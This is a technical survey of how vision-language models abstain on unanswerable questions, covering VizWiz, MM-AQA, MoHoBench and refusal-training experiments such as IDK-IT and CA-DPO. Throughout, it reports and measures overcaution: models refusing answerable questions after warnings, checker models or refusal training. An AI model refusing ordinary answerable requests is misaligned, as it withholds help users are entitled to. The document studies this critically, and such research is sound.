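These comparisons need to account for chance. If a model samples its responses at random and gets each question right 90% of the time, about 9% of questions will go from right to wrong between two runs, even without any training. Zhang avoids this by always using the model's most probable next word. Even then, some of the lost answers may have been lucky guesses, since a model guessing at random among four options has a one-in-four chance of being correct before training.

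### How researchers obtain unanswerable questions

*VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset that includes unanswerable questions from people who wanted the answers. Blind people took photographs with their phones and recorded a spoken question about each one. One user asked what type of pills a photograph showed, and another asked who a letter was for. The photographers couldn't check whether the picture was sharp or showed the right thing. Ten crowd workers responded to each of about 31,000 questions, and they could reply "unsuitable image" if the picture was too poor or "unanswerable" if it didn't contain the answer.

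The workers judged about 28% of the questions unanswerable. With that mix, B would score 69.8% and A 57.6%, so caution like B's could suit these users even if it would annoy someone who takes clear photographs. However, the dataset doesn't perfectly represent what blind people ask. Gurari and colleagues removed about 15% of the candidate entries, mainly to protect privacy, including photographs of prescriptions, financial statements and addressed mail. They removed about another 15% because the question was missing.

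Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *UNK-VQA*, argue that many unanswerable VizWiz questions are too easy to spot because the picture has little to do with the question. They start instead with ordinary questions about photographs and alter either the question or the image. They change the question by replacing a noun with a related one, such as "bridge" with "tunnel", or by adding or removing a negation. To change the image, they swap it for a similar one that lacks the key object, black the object out, or cover it with another part of the picture.

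An altered question may still be answerable, so at least three people labelled each of the 10,000 items and the majority decided. Of the items that stayed answerable, 35.7% kept their original answer. When people called an item unanswerable, they most often said they couldn't understand it clearly. A model may therefore abstain correctly on some items because it is responding to odd wording rather than to missing visual evidence.

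Miyai and colleagues altered MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark, and removed unsuitable items by hand. They deleted the correct option from 820 questions, replaced the options in 919 with those from a different question, and paired 356 with the wrong image.

The questions with a deleted option aren't quite "unanswerable" in the usual sense, because the image can still show the answer. Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen clock at ten past four, and the question asks for the time but offers only "half past nine", "noon" and "quarter to three". Miyai and colleagues count an answer close to the deleted option as a success, so "ten past four" would pass, as would "none of the above". A high score on this part of MM-UPD can therefore come from correct answers as well as from abstention.

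### Shortcuts

Making a question unanswerable can leave traces that a model learns to recognise. He and Chen looked for these traces by giving Qwen2.5-VL-7B only the image or only the text of each item, then training a small classifier on the model's internal representation to predict whether the question was answerable.

The clearest case of images revealing which questions are unanswerable was in *TUBench* (2024), a set of hand-made unanswerable questions about four kinds of image. *TUBench* made some table questions unanswerable by blanking out cells. A classifier that used only the image reached over 99% accuracy on the most predictable category but 60.9% over the whole set, so the problem is concentrated in part of the set.

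A model trained on tables with empty cells could learn to refuse whenever it detects one. It would then refuse to read a visible price because an unrelated cell is empty. If all the answerable questions in the test use complete tables, the model's false abstention rate would still be zero. A better test would include answerable questions about tables with empty cells elsewhere.

On MM-UPD, the text-only classifier reached 90.2%. This is less clearly a flaw, because the text included the answer options. If a question about colour comes with a list of cities, a person can see the mismatch without looking at the photograph. Abstaining on such an item is right, but it is very weak evidence of visual ability. On UNK-VQA, where Guo and colleagues had filtered out unnatural wording and chosen similar replacement images, the classifiers reached only about 54% from the text and 53% from the image.

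A successful classifier shows that a shortcut exists, but vision-language models may not use it. To find out whether they do, researchers would need to remove the trace and see whether the models' abstentions change.

### Recognising an abstention

All of these measures require a person or program to decide whether a response is an abstention. The simplest method is string matching, which searches the response for phrases such as "cannot determine" or "I don't know". It misses refusals that use unexpected wording. It also wrongly counts a response like "I can't determine the brand, but the clock shows ten past four" as an abstention, even though the refusal concerns something nobody asked about.

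String matching can also mark correct answers as wrong. Wang and colleagues found that searching for the reference answer missed correct responses that were worded differently, so they had a language model recheck every response the search had marked wrong.

Automated scoring can also count formatting failures as caution. The video study counted any response its program couldn't read as an abstention. This affected only 3 of 300 responses, but a training method that damaged a model's formatting could raise the measured abstention rate without making the model more cautious.

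Test builders can avoid interpreting prose by offering an explicit option such as "Unanswerable" or "None of the above". The model then responds with a single letter and has to either abstain or answer. But offering the option also reveals that abstaining is allowed, which can change the result a great deal. When He and Chen asked eight openly available models questions directly, the models abstained on 11.4% of the unanswerable ones and none of the answerable ones. When they asked the same models to judge whether each question was answerable, the models called 78.0% of the unanswerable questions unanswerable, but also 22.8% of the answerable ones. A false abstention rate measured before training in one format therefore can't be compared with a rate measured after training in the other.

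Many recent studies use another language model to judge whether a response is an abstention. The judge can recognise abstentions with unfamiliar wording, but it needs a rule for mixed responses such as "I can't determine the time, but it's probably ten past four". This would be an abstention under string matching for refusal phrases, but an attempted answer under Suresh and colleagues' definitions. Miyai and colleagues first try to match a response to one of the options and use ChatGPT only if that fails, so "I can't tell, but probably B" might be counted as B without ChatGPT judging it.

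The truthful rate also has a gap. Song and colleagues' judge checks separately for a correct answer and for a refusal, and their formula adds the two shares. As written, the formula could count a response twice if it both refuses and correctly answers an "unknown" question.

The rule for scoring mixed responses can change a comparison substantially. Suppose 15 of B's 30 false abstentions are mixed responses that give the right answer. Under string matching, B has a false abstention rate of 30% and 62 correct answers. Under Suresh and colleagues' definitions, B has a rate of 15% and 77 correct answers, only three fewer than A.

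## Tests of released models on answerable and unanswerable questions

When asked ordinary questions with no mention of abstention, three well-known models from 2025 refused fewer than 2% of the answerable questions and answered most of the unanswerable ones. This suggests that training against hallucination had not made them refuse ordinary questions too readily. Their false abstention rates rose substantially only when researchers added a warning against mistakes, a confidence cut-off or a second model to check the answers.

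### Plain questions

*Knowing When Not to Answer* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the openly available Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Its test set, MM-AQA, has 1,137 answerable questions and 942 unanswerable ones, which the researchers made by altering answerable ones. About a quarter of the questions are university-level science problems with diagrams, and the rest concern long documents with charts and tables. Some of the 22 kinds of alteration mask parts of a diagram or hide pages that contain the evidence, and others change the question, for example by asking about a year that the document doesn't cover.

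The paper gives each model's overall and correct abstention rates, and the false abstention rate can be calculated from them. With a plain prompt, Claude abstained on 8.6% of the 1,526 document questions, or about 131. It abstained on 17.0% of the 689 unanswerable ones, or about 117. The remaining 14 abstentions were on the 837 answerable questions, so its false abstention rate was 1.7%. By the same calculation, the rate was 0.5% for GPT-5 and 1.0% for Qwen. On the science questions, no model's rate was above 1.4%.

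There was very little over-abstention on these questions, so no kind of training can have caused much of it here. Exam problems and document queries may produce unusually little over-abstention, though, because they resemble the benchmarks that developers use to select models for accuracy. Models might respond more cautiously to a blurry phone photograph.

### The cost of warnings and checkers

The same researchers then tried to make the models more careful. In one method, they warned the model in the prompt that the writer would be imprisoned and fined if it made mistakes, and told it to answer only if it was very confident. In another, a second instance of the same model checked the first one's answer. In the single-pass version, this checker could either approve the answer or replace it with "I Don't Know".

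The table shows the results for the document questions. The second and third columns of figures are calculated from the paper's published rates.

| Set-up | Answerable: correct | Answerable: abstained | Answerable: wrong | Unanswerable: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, plain prompt | 67.3% | 1.7% | 31.0% | 17.0% |
| Claude, warning | 64.6% | 9.4% | 26.0% | 71.2% |
| Claude, checker | 46.2% | 42.4% | 11.4% | 85.2% |
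| GPT-5, plain prompt | 62.9% | 0.5% | 36.6% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5, warning | 61.2% | 6.8% | 32.0% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5, checker | 55.8% | 20.7% | 23.5% | 69.4% |
| Qwen, plain prompt | 58.2% | 1.0% | 40.8% | 3.6% |
| Qwen, warning | 59.8% | 6.9% | 33.3% | 37.9% |
| Qwen, checker | 45.0% | 31.6% | 23.4% | 64.4% |

The warning did little harm to accuracy here. It raised Claude's correct abstention rate by 54 points and lowered its accuracy on answerable questions by less than 3 points. Qwen refused about 49 more answerable questions, yet its accuracy rose slightly (by less than the margin of error), so most of those refusals probably replaced wrong answers. The warning did more harm to GPT-5 on the science questions, where its false abstention rate rose from 1.4% to 11.0% and its accuracy fell from 68.3% to 61.8%.

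The checker removed many more correct answers. Apart from chance differences between runs, all of these losses were over-abstentions. Per hundred answerable document questions, Claude's checker removed about 21 correct answers and about 20 wrong ones, while GPT-5's removed about 7 correct answers and about 13 wrong ones.

Some of this caution was written into the checker's instructions. They described a wrong approval as worse than abstaining and required the checker to abstain if it judged the answer incorrect and the reasoning poor, even when the evidence was complete.

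In another version, the checker could send an answer back for up to three rounds of revision. GPT-5's accuracy on answerable document questions recovered to 60.1%, but its correct abstention rate fell to 48.9%. The extra rounds made almost no difference for Claude.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* summarizes the trade-off by reporting that no system exceeded 65% on both accuracy on answerable questions and correct abstention. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since Claude with the warning only just missed it on documents, with 64.6% accuracy and 71.2% correct abstention. The result also partly reflects how hard the questions are. With the plain prompt, Claude got only 67.3% of the answerable questions right, so a version that never refused a question it could answer would have exceeded the threshold by about two points.

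### Which answers Claude would have lost

The cleanest count of over-abstentions comes from a test in which Claude rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers treated low-rated answers as abstentions only afterwards, so their choice of cut-off did not affect the answers.

When only answers rated 1 for confidence counted as abstentions, Claude abstained on 14 of the 553 science questions, all of them unanswerable. When answers rated 4 or below counted, it abstained on 250, of which 149 were unanswerable and 101 were answerable. Claude had answered 39 of those 101 correctly. Raising the cut-off therefore led it to abstain on 135 more unanswerable questions and lose 39 correct answers, or about 3.5 additional correct abstentions for each correct answer lost. Claude's confidence was a better guide on the documents than on the science diagrams. On the document questions, the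 same change added 348 correct abstentions and lost 56 correct answers, a ratio of about six to one.

A prompt that worked well on one set could also do badly on the other. The researchers asked Claude to list what evidence was present and what was missing before deciding whether to answer. With this prompt, Claude correctly answered 64.3% of the answerable science questions, slightly more than with the plain prompt, and abstained on 62.8% of the unanswerable ones. On the documents, its correct abstention rate rose to 82.8%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 67.3% to 46.4%.

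Checking whether repeated answers agree did worse, although Kalai and colleagues found it useful on short factual questions. Claude answered each science question ten times, and the researchers counted an abstention if no answer appeared more than five times. Accuracy on the answerable questions was 49.0%, compared with 60.6% when Claude never abstained, and Claude abstained on only 17.3% of the unanswerable questions.

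Claude's abstention rate also depended on how the questions had been altered. With the warning and an instruction to reason step by step, it abstained on 86.4% of document questions whose evidence the researchers had removed, but on only 37.6% of those where they had left the evidence intact and added a note contradicting the document. The lower figure may not be a failure, since a careful reader might trust the document, ignore the note and answer. Human annotators confirmed that nearly all of a sample of the unanswerable items were unanswerable, but the sample covered all the kinds of alteration together.

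### A prompt with only one number to choose

The highest false abstention rate in any of these surveys is 97.2%, for LLaVA in *VisionTrap*. The unanswerable part of that test has 1,500 questions about 300 pictures of impossible scenes, animals fused with objects, and fictional characters. One example is a question about what a mechanical horse consumes to keep its machinery running. The answerable part has 1,000 questions from VQA v2, a standard set of questions about ordinary photographs. The prompt included an instruction to return the number 5 if the model's answer matched phrases such as "The answer is unknown."

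LLaVA refused the answerable questions slightly more often than the unanswerable ones (96.7%). Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on about 60% of the unanswerable questions and 15% of the answerable ones, the lowest false abstention rate of the four models. Across the three kinds of picture, GPT-4o's correct abstention rate ranged from 69% to 93% and GPT-4.1's from 50% to 81%.

These false abstention rates are far above those in MM-AQA with a plain prompt, and the *VisionTrap* prompt may be why. The version used for this comparison had no answer options but still included the instruction to "just write the option number". The only number in the prompt was 5, the code for abstaining, so a model that followed the format literally could only abstain.

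That would explain LLaVA's result better than caution does. When the unanswerable questions came with four options, LLaVA abstained on at most 4% of them and mostly picked the first option, so it seems to have been choosing a number with little regard for the picture. The more capable models evidently worked around the faulty instruction much of the time, but it may have raised their false abstention rates too. Even a well-written prompt of this type can raise them, since the models He and Chen tested wrongly rejected answerable questions only when explicitly asked to judge answerability.

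In some responses, the model picked an ordinary option but justified it by calling the question's premise nonsensical. The test scored these responses as answers, although they are close to mixed responses. The correct abstention rates therefore probably understate how often the models detected a problem with the question.

*VisionTrap* also reports that PaliGemma, another openly available model, refused to answer 245 of 500 questions about surreal pictures, saying that, as a base model, it wasn't trained to answer the question. The reply doesn't refer to anything in the picture, and the paper doesn't report testing PaliGemma on ordinary questions.

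### Surveys without answerable questions

The largest survey of vision-language models has the same gap. Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MoHoBench*, tested 28 models on 12,158 questions about 2,334 images, every one of them unanswerable. For a picture of elephants near water, they give an example of each of their four kinds of question:

- a context-dependent question asks why the elephants are gathering there;
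- a question with a false premise asks how they keep warm in the blizzard;
- a subjective or philosophical question asks whether the picture evokes the interconnectedness of living beings;
- a vague question asks for the colour of "the thing behind them".

Their first metric is the refusal rate. A language model uses a written caption of the image to judge whether each response is a refusal, including indirect refusals such as a comment that the matter is complex. A second judge scores, from 1 to 10, how well each refusal is explained and how helpful each response is, whether or not it is a refusal. The automatic judgements agreed with human ones 91% of the time. In the AAAI 2026 version of the paper, Zhu and colleagues add that the human annotators agreed with each other 95% of the time.

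Refusal rates averaged 21.3% and ranged from 7.4% for QVQ-72B-Preview to 55.3% for Llama-3.2-90B-Vision. Model size only weakly predicted refusal, with a correlation of 0.46 among the openly available models. Refusals scored 6.1 for their explanations, and responses overall scored 7.0 for helpfulness.

The low average is partly due to how Zhu and colleagues chose the questions. To make the benchmark harder, they gave candidate questions to five strong models and kept only those that at least three of the models tried to answer. MM-AQA's filter instead favoured questions that models recognise as unanswerable, since it accepted an altered question when two models agreed that it was unanswerable and sent disagreements to people. Because the filters favoured opposite kinds of questions, correct abstention rates from the two benchmarks can't be compared.

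The subjective questions also lower the average. They make up a third of the set, and Zhu and colleagues report that most models refused fewer than 5% of them and call this a systemic shortcoming. But someone who asks whether a photograph evokes a sense of connection presumably wants an opinion, and a model that gives one hasn't invented anything about the picture.

The test had no answerable questions, so it can't show whether Llama-3.2-90B-Vision refused so often because it recognised missing evidence or because it refuses a lot in general. The model also had the lowest scores for explanation and helpfulness, which suggests that many of its refusals were stock phrases that might well appear on answerable questions too. To settle this, the test would need to pair each item with an answerable question, such as how many elephants are in the picture.

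Zhu and colleagues combine their three metrics into an index that scores models higher when they do well on all three. The index doesn't solve the problem, because all three metrics are measured on unanswerable questions.

### Damaged pictures

Zhu and colleagues tested whether models refuse more often when images are harder to make out, using 250 of their images and 1,000 questions. They made three degraded copies of each image, two with different kinds of random noise and one with the contrast cut to a fifth. They compared the refusal rates of five Llama and Qwen models on the originals and the copies.

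Both kinds of noise generally made the models refuse less. Reducing the contrast raised refusals in some models and slightly lowered them in others. Zhu and colleagues propose that noise leaves enough visible structure to give a model false confidence, while low contrast hides the details altogether.

Fewer refusals may have another explanation, at least for questions with false premises. To reject a question about elephants in a blizzard, a model has to detect that there's no snow. If noise obscures the ground, the model may have less evidence against the premise and so accept it. Refusals would then fall without any increase in the model's confidence about what the image shows.

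The experiment did not measure false abstention. The questions were unanswerable both before and after the images were damaged, so every additional refusal counted as an improvement. With answerable questions, the researchers could have checked whether the models that refused more at low contrast also began to refuse questions that a person could still answer from the darkened picture.

### Post-training that reduces abstention

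Post-training, the training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, can also make a model less willing to abstain. The best evidence comes from text-only models. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) assembled 20 datasets for *AbstentionBench*, including more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. For some of the mathematics and science questions, they deleted the background facts and kept only the final question.

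DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B are trained for step-by-step reasoning. Both were built from ordinary assistants, the first from Llama 3.3 70B and the second from Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models' correct abstention rates were 24% lower on average than those of the original assistants. Their reasoning often expressed doubt before a definite final answer, and in some cases they made up the missing facts. Giving s1.1 more room to reason improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

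A second comparison followed the Tülu 3 family of models through three stages of post-training. The first two, supervised fine-tuning and DPO, raised the correct abstention rate on most kinds of question. Questions with missing background were an exception. Abstention on those dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, possibly because the training data contained few examples of them. The third stage, reinforcement learning that rewards verifiably correct answers, lowered the correct abstention rate, which fits the argument about accuracy-only grading.

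Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly enough to include caveats and expressions of uncertainty, so some of the drop in abstention may reflect fewer hedges rather than fewer refusals. The language model that judged the responses agreed with human labels only 88% of the time.

The drop concerns unanswerable questions, so it doesn't show whether reasoning training also reduced needless refusals. Kirichenko and colleagues also measured precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were justified, and found it generally high. But precision depends on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, so it can't replace the false abstention rate.

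Something similar may happen in vision-language models. QVQ-72B-Preview, which was trained for visual reasoning, had the lowest refusal rate in *MoHoBench*. But this is only one model, and it was one of the five that Zhu and colleagues used to select their questions, though Llama-3.2-90B-Vision, which refused the most, was also one of the five.

### Differences between released models

Unlike the comparisons in *AbstentionBench*, most comparisons between released models don't hold the starting model fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 differ in training data, safety training and ability to read documents, and they may also have had different training against hallucination. Any of these differences could explain why Claude had twice GPT-5's false abstention rate on documents when both had the same checker instructions.

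*MoHoBench* includes seven sizes of InternVL2.5, each with and without an extra round of preference optimisation. Comparing the two versions at each size would help isolate the effect of training. But InternVL's developers used that round mainly to improve reasoning, and the benchmark has no answerable questions, so it can't measure needless refusals.

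## Experiments that train models to refuse

Models trained on examples of refusal start to refuse questions they could have answered. In one case, a model that had never refused before this training declined 36% of the questions in a test about everyday photographs, and at least 40% of those refusals were on questions it used to get right. The size of the effect depends on which questions developers pair with refusals in the training data, and probably on whether they also train the model to prefer a correct answer to a refusal.

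### Refusing questions that are too hard

In 2024, Wang and colleagues ran an early controlled experiment, InBoL, on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. They took questions from three existing datasets, which cover ordinary photographs, school science and the naming of specific things such as landmarks or species. They sorted the questions into "known", "mixed" and "unknown" by the original model's confidence (its share of correct answers over several tries), with thresholds at 80% and 20%. They also added unanswerable questions, making some by pairing a question with the wrong photograph and having GPT-4o write others, and treated them all as unknown with a confidence of zero.

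One of the two training methods, IDK-IT ("I don't know" instruction tuning), is supervised fine-tuning on about 11,000 examples that pair known questions with correct answers and unknown questions with refusals. It leaves out the mixed questions.

CA-DPO (confidence-aware DPO) uses about 24,000 preference pairs. They favour the correct answer over a refusal on known questions, and a refusal over a wrong answer on unknown ones. A mixed question gets two pairs, one that prefers the correct answer to a wrong one and one that prefers the refusal to a wrong one. If $k$ is the model's original confidence on the question, the loss is

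$$-\Big[k \log \sigma\big(\beta[\Delta(y_{w1}) - \Delta(y_{l1})]\big) + (1-k)\log \sigma\big(\beta[\Delta(y_{w2}) - \Delta(y_{l2})]\big)\Big]$$

averaged over the questions, where the subscripts 1 and 2 mark the two pairs. For known and unknown questions the two pairs are identical, so the weights add up to 1 and this is ordinary DPO. The weighting matters only for mixed questions. If the model reads a clock correctly six times in ten, the first update pushes up the correct time with weight 0.6 and the refusal with weight 0.4, and it pushes down the wrong time in both pairs. No pair on a mixed question compares the correct answer with the refusal directly.

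Wang and colleagues tested the models on four question sets that weren't used in training. A-OKVQA has questions about photographs that need some everyday knowledge, GQA has questions about objects and their relations, MMBench is a general multiple-choice test, and MMMU has university-level exam questions. The original LLaVA-1.5-7B refused none of the questions.

| Test set | Original: correct | IDK-IT: correct | IDK-IT: refused | CA-DPO: correct | CA-DPO: refused |
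|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | 78.6% | 55.5% | 36.2% | 72.2% | 17.6% |
| GQA | 59.7% | 50.5% | 23.9% | 60.4% | 13.0% |
| MMBench | 62.8% | 46.4% | 39.1% | 58.4% | 18.1% |
| MMMU | 34.7% | 15.2% | 69.7% | 19.7% | 56.7% |

These totals prove some over-abstention. The original model got 21.4% of the A-OKVQA questions wrong and the IDK-IT model refused 36.2%, so the IDK-IT model must have refused at least 14.8% that the original had answered correctly. The true figure is probably higher, since the IDK-IT model still answered 8.3% of the questions wrong, and the original likely got some of those wrong too.

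The refusals were also not very selective. The IDK-IT model answered 55.5% of the A-OKVQA questions correctly, compared with about 50% for a model that skipped 36.2% of them at random. CA-DPO was more selective, with 72.2% correct compared with 64.7% for random refusals at its rate.

Whether IDK-IT counts as an improvement depends on the test set. On MMBench, the model gave about 16 fewer correct answers per hundred questions after IDK-IT and made about 23 fewer errors, so the trust score, which weighs correct answers and errors equally, rose from 25.6 to 31.9. On A-OKVQA, it gave 23 fewer correct answers and made 13 fewer errors, and the trust score fell from 57.1 to 47.2. The original model was more accurate on A-OKVQA, so it had fewer errors to avoid and more correct answers to lose. The larger LLaVA-1.5-13B started with higher accuracy on MMBench than the smaller model, and its trust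 score there stayed about the same (35.9 before IDK-IT and 35.6 after).

On MMMU, even CA-DPO cut correct answers by over 40%. A fair number of the lost answers were presumably lucky guesses, since the original model was right on only about a third of the questions and most of them are multiple choice.

Wang and colleagues also trained a baseline on about as many examples as IDK-IT, with the same kind of supervised training, but the target was a refusal only if the question was unanswerable. If the question was answerable, the target was the correct answer, even when the original model usually got it wrong. This baseline refused 3.5% of the A-OKVQA questions, 2.8% of GQA, 1.7% of MMMU and 0.3% of MMBench. It still learned to refuse many questions that need information the image doesn't contain. On BeyondVisQA, a set of such questions, it refused 56.0%, compared with 25.5% for the original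 model and 75.3% for IDK-IT.

Most of the needless refusals in IDK-IT seem to come from the examples that teach the model to refuse hard questions. This is plausible because hard and easy questions can look alike.

### What the uncertain questions teach

Developers have a real choice about whether to train the model to refuse mixed questions, since it sometimes gets them right. Wang and colleagues kept the pairs on known and unknown questions the same and varied only the pairs on mixed ones. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's averages over the same four test sets. The original model averaged 58.9% correct with no refusals.

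| Pairs on mixed questions | Loss | Correct | Refused | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal over wrong answer | DPO | 50.3% | 29.5% | 30.1 |
| Correct answer over wrong answer | DPO | 55.1% | 18.6% | 28.8 |
| Both | DPO | 52.9% | 20.4% | 26.1 |
| Both, weighted by confidence | CA-DPO | 52.7% | 26.4% | 31.7 |

Swapping the first kind of pair for the second cut refusals by 11 points and recovered about 5 points of correct answers. The other 6 points or so became wrong answers, so the trust score fell slightly. The confidence weighting seems to have helped the 7B model choose which questions to refuse. Compared with plain DPO on the same pairs, the model trained with CA-DPO refused 6 points more and lost almost no correct answers. At 13B, the two methods' trust scores were much closer, at 32.5 and 31.2, and a gap that small could be chance.

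Even the second row has a refusal rate of 18.6%, although the mixed questions in that run never rewarded a refusal. The model learned to refuse from the pairs on unknown questions, and it also refused on test sets it hadn't seen. The loss appeared only on these unfamiliar tests. On 1,000 new questions from the same sources as the training data, some of them unanswerable, CA-DPO raised the share of correct answers from 46.1% to 49.1%.

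### Refusing facts the model doesn't know

Song and colleagues repeated the idea in 2026 with questions that depend on knowledge. They started from InfoSeek, a dataset about specific and often obscure things in photographs, and used a stronger model to keep only items with a clear picture, a precise answer and a question that couldn't be answered by reading text or just looking. If LLaVA-1.5 failed on one of these, it probably didn't know the fact. They counted a question as known if the model answered it correctly at least seven times in ten. About 60% of the 20,000 training questions and 60% of the 3,000 test questions met this standard.

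They used the same preference pairs as Wang and colleagues for known and unknown questions. They had no middle category, so the preferred response to a question the model got right six times in ten was a refusal.

Song and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses alone, then compared three kinds of preference optimisation: DPO; CPO, which drops the reference model; and ORPO, which adds a preference term to ordinary supervised training. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's results when the prompt did not mention refusing. All figures are shares of the whole test set, so the second column of figures can reach at most 40%.

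| Training | Correct | Unknown and refused | Truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 1.8% | 47.6% |
| Supervised | 34.4% | 32.7% | 67.1% |
| DPO | 51.9% | 5.5% | 57.4% |
| CPO | 44.4% | 13.9% | 58.3% |
| ORPO | 45.9% | 14.1% | 60.0% |

Supervised training has by far the best truthful rate, which is Song and colleagues' headline measure, but it also lost a quarter of the correct answers. They instead favour ORPO, which kept the correct answers and refused about a third of the unknown questions. A reader who cares about over-abstention would probably agree with them.

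They attribute the lost answers to refusals of known facts, which they call an "alignment tax". They define a category for these refusals but don't report how many there were. In one test of the 13B model, the prompt told it to admit ignorance and included two worked examples. Of the test questions, 40% were labelled unknown and 60% known. After supervised training, the model refused almost all the unknown questions (39.8% of the whole test) and answered 27.5% of all questions correctly. Even if all the correct answers were to known questions, the model refused or got wrong at least 54% of the known ones. Most of these were probably refusals, because a model that refuses nearly every unknown question is unlikely to make that many new mistakes on known ones. The truthful rate also fell in this test, from 69.4% for the original model to 67.3%.

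According to Song and colleagues, DPO started from the model that supervised training had produced, whose refusals of unknown questions amounted to 32.7 points. In the DPO row the figure is 5.5, so DPO must have undone most of the refusal behavior the model had just learned. The mix of training pairs may explain the drop, since the refusal template was the rejected response in about 12,000 pairs and the preferred one in about 8,000. In the toy calculation for DPO, that mix gives a net push against the template on every input. ORPO used the same pairs, but its supervised term kept training the model to copy the refusals.

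Song and colleagues also measured how training changed the model's likelihood of refusing known and unknown questions. They made the 7B model produce "I don't know" in response to every test question and recorded the average log-probability of each token (a word or piece of a word). After ORPO, it had risen from −0.80 to −0.63 on unknown questions and from −0.88 to −0.76 on known ones. The gap between the two grew only from 0.08 to 0.13, though Song and colleagues take it as proof that the model had learned the limits of its knowledge. The rise on known questions (0.12) was about 70% of the rise on unknown ones (0.17). This is roughly what the toy calculation predicts when training raises the general tendency to refuse as well as the tendency to refuse unknown questions specifically.

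### Refusing only unanswerable questions

Suresh and colleagues paired refusals with questions that can't be answered from the image, whatever the model knows. They trained three newer open models on 10,000 examples, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO, ORPO and SimPO, another preference method that works without a reference model. They then tested the models on 900 unanswerable MoHoBench questions about images outside the training set. The table shows how often each model refused with no added instruction, with the rate of mixed responses in brackets.

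| Training | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% (1.8%) | 26.6% (1.6%) | 34.7% (2.4%) |
| Supervised | 87.7% (27.9%) | 90.3% (17.1%) | 94.9% (17.7%) |
| DPO | 40.4% (2.1%) | 31.1% (1.0%) | 88.7% (24.1%) |
| ORPO | 83.9% (33.2%) | 87.3% (13.4%) | 94.2% (22.3%) |
| SimPO | 20.0% (2.8%) | 27.7% (1.7%) | 38.9% (2.6%) |

The same DPO recipe barely changed InternVL3-8B but made Qwen2.5-VL-7B refuse nearly nine questions in ten. Qwen refused somewhat more before training, but not by enough to explain the difference. It would be risky to predict one model's refusal rate from another's, even after the same training.

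Mixed responses, in which a model says it can't tell and then guesses, inflate the reported refusal rates. Suresh and colleagues' definitions class them as attempted answers, but the judge model can't have applied this strictly. InternVL3-2B gave 251 mixed responses after supervised training, yet the judge counted only 111 responses as attempted answers. At least 140 of the "refusals" therefore also tried to answer, and the share of clean refusals was at most 72%, not the reported 87.7%. The model learned to word a refusal more reliably than to withhold a guess. Refusals still increased greatly when Suresh and colleagues left out the mixed responses.

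Each trained model received the prompt "Explain what is in the image" for the 176 test images, as a check for needless refusals. None of the twelve models ever refused.

This result is some evidence against blanket refusal, but little evidence about how a model handles specific questions. A model can always describe something in a picture, so the request doesn't test whether it can judge if a particular fact is visible. If the clock is hard to read, it can describe the kettle instead. The request is also worded very differently from the training questions, so a model could learn to refuse anything that resembles a MoHoBench question and still describe every picture. A question such as "How many elephants are there?" about the same images would have been a much harder test. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that they had no matched answerable questions.

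The other check was MMMU, which is better evidence because its questions have specific answers. On 650 of them, the change in accuracy ranged from −2.2 to +0.9 points across the twelve trained models, and every confidence interval included zero. A model that had begun refusing many exam questions would have lost more accuracy. The largest turnover in correct answers was in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost 42 of its 304 after supervised training and gained 28 others. Even if all 42 had become refusals, they would make up 6.5% of the questions.

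The contrast with IDK-IT, which made LLaVA refuse 70% of MMMU, fits the idea that over-abstention comes mostly from training on refusals for hard questions. Wang and colleagues' baseline had refusals only for unanswerable questions, and its MMMU accuracy also barely changed, from 34.7% to 34.2%. Models trained this way may still refuse answerable questions that lack lettered options, though. Most MMMU questions have such options and MoHoBench questions don't, so a model could treat the format as a sign that it should answer.

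At least 5,000 of Suresh and colleagues' 10,000 training examples were unanswerable questions, since they reused that many in a later experiment on how the original models respond to such questions. If the rest were also unanswerable, nothing in the training discouraged the models from refusing answerable questions.

To guard against over-refusal, Zhu and colleagues, who built MoHoBench, mixed their refusal data one to one with RLHF-V, a dataset of responses to images in which people had corrected the hallucinations. After supervised training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 98.9% of the unanswerable questions, up from 28.9%, while its MMMU accuracy slipped from 50.9% to 49.8%. The refusals also became less well explained. Their average score for explanation fell from 7.0 to 3.1 out of ten, where 3 or less means the model gave no reason. Zhu and colleagues didn't test ordinary open-ended questions,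 so it isn't clear how well the mixing prevented over-refusal.

### The same question with the wrong image

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) measured false abstention on questions with specific answers. They used the same questions to test for "mirage", which is when a model answers a question about an image it was never shown. For example, someone might ask about a chest X-ray but attach a blank file or another patient's scan, and the model describes the expected findings anyway.

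They argue that ordinary training hardly discourages this. The best model that ignores images has a training loss only slightly above the best model that uses them, and the difference is

$$I(A; V \mid Q)$$

which is the information that the image $V$ adds about the answer $A$ once the question $Q$ is known. If people can often guess the answer from the question, this is small. Ordinary training data also contains no missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns what to do with one.

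The method has two stages. The first trains only the projector, the component that passes image features to the language model. The projector is trained to match each question with its own image out of five candidates, without using the answers. The second stage freezes the projector and trains small add-on weights in the language model. Each of 3,000 questions appears four times: with its own image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same domain (such as another X-ray) and a wrong image from a different domain. The training target is the answer when the question has its own image, and a sentence declining to answer otherwise.

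The order of the stages mattered a lot for some models. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, running the projector stage last eliminated the learned refusals on wrong images, and the model had more mirages than it started with. On Gemma-3-12B, that order worked slightly better than the intended one.

With the intended order, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on blank images and from 37.5% to 24.4% on wrong images from the same domain, averaged over four training runs. False abstention on the correct images rose from 2.6% to 14.8%, though the judge model may have counted some responses that failed to answer the question without openly refusing.

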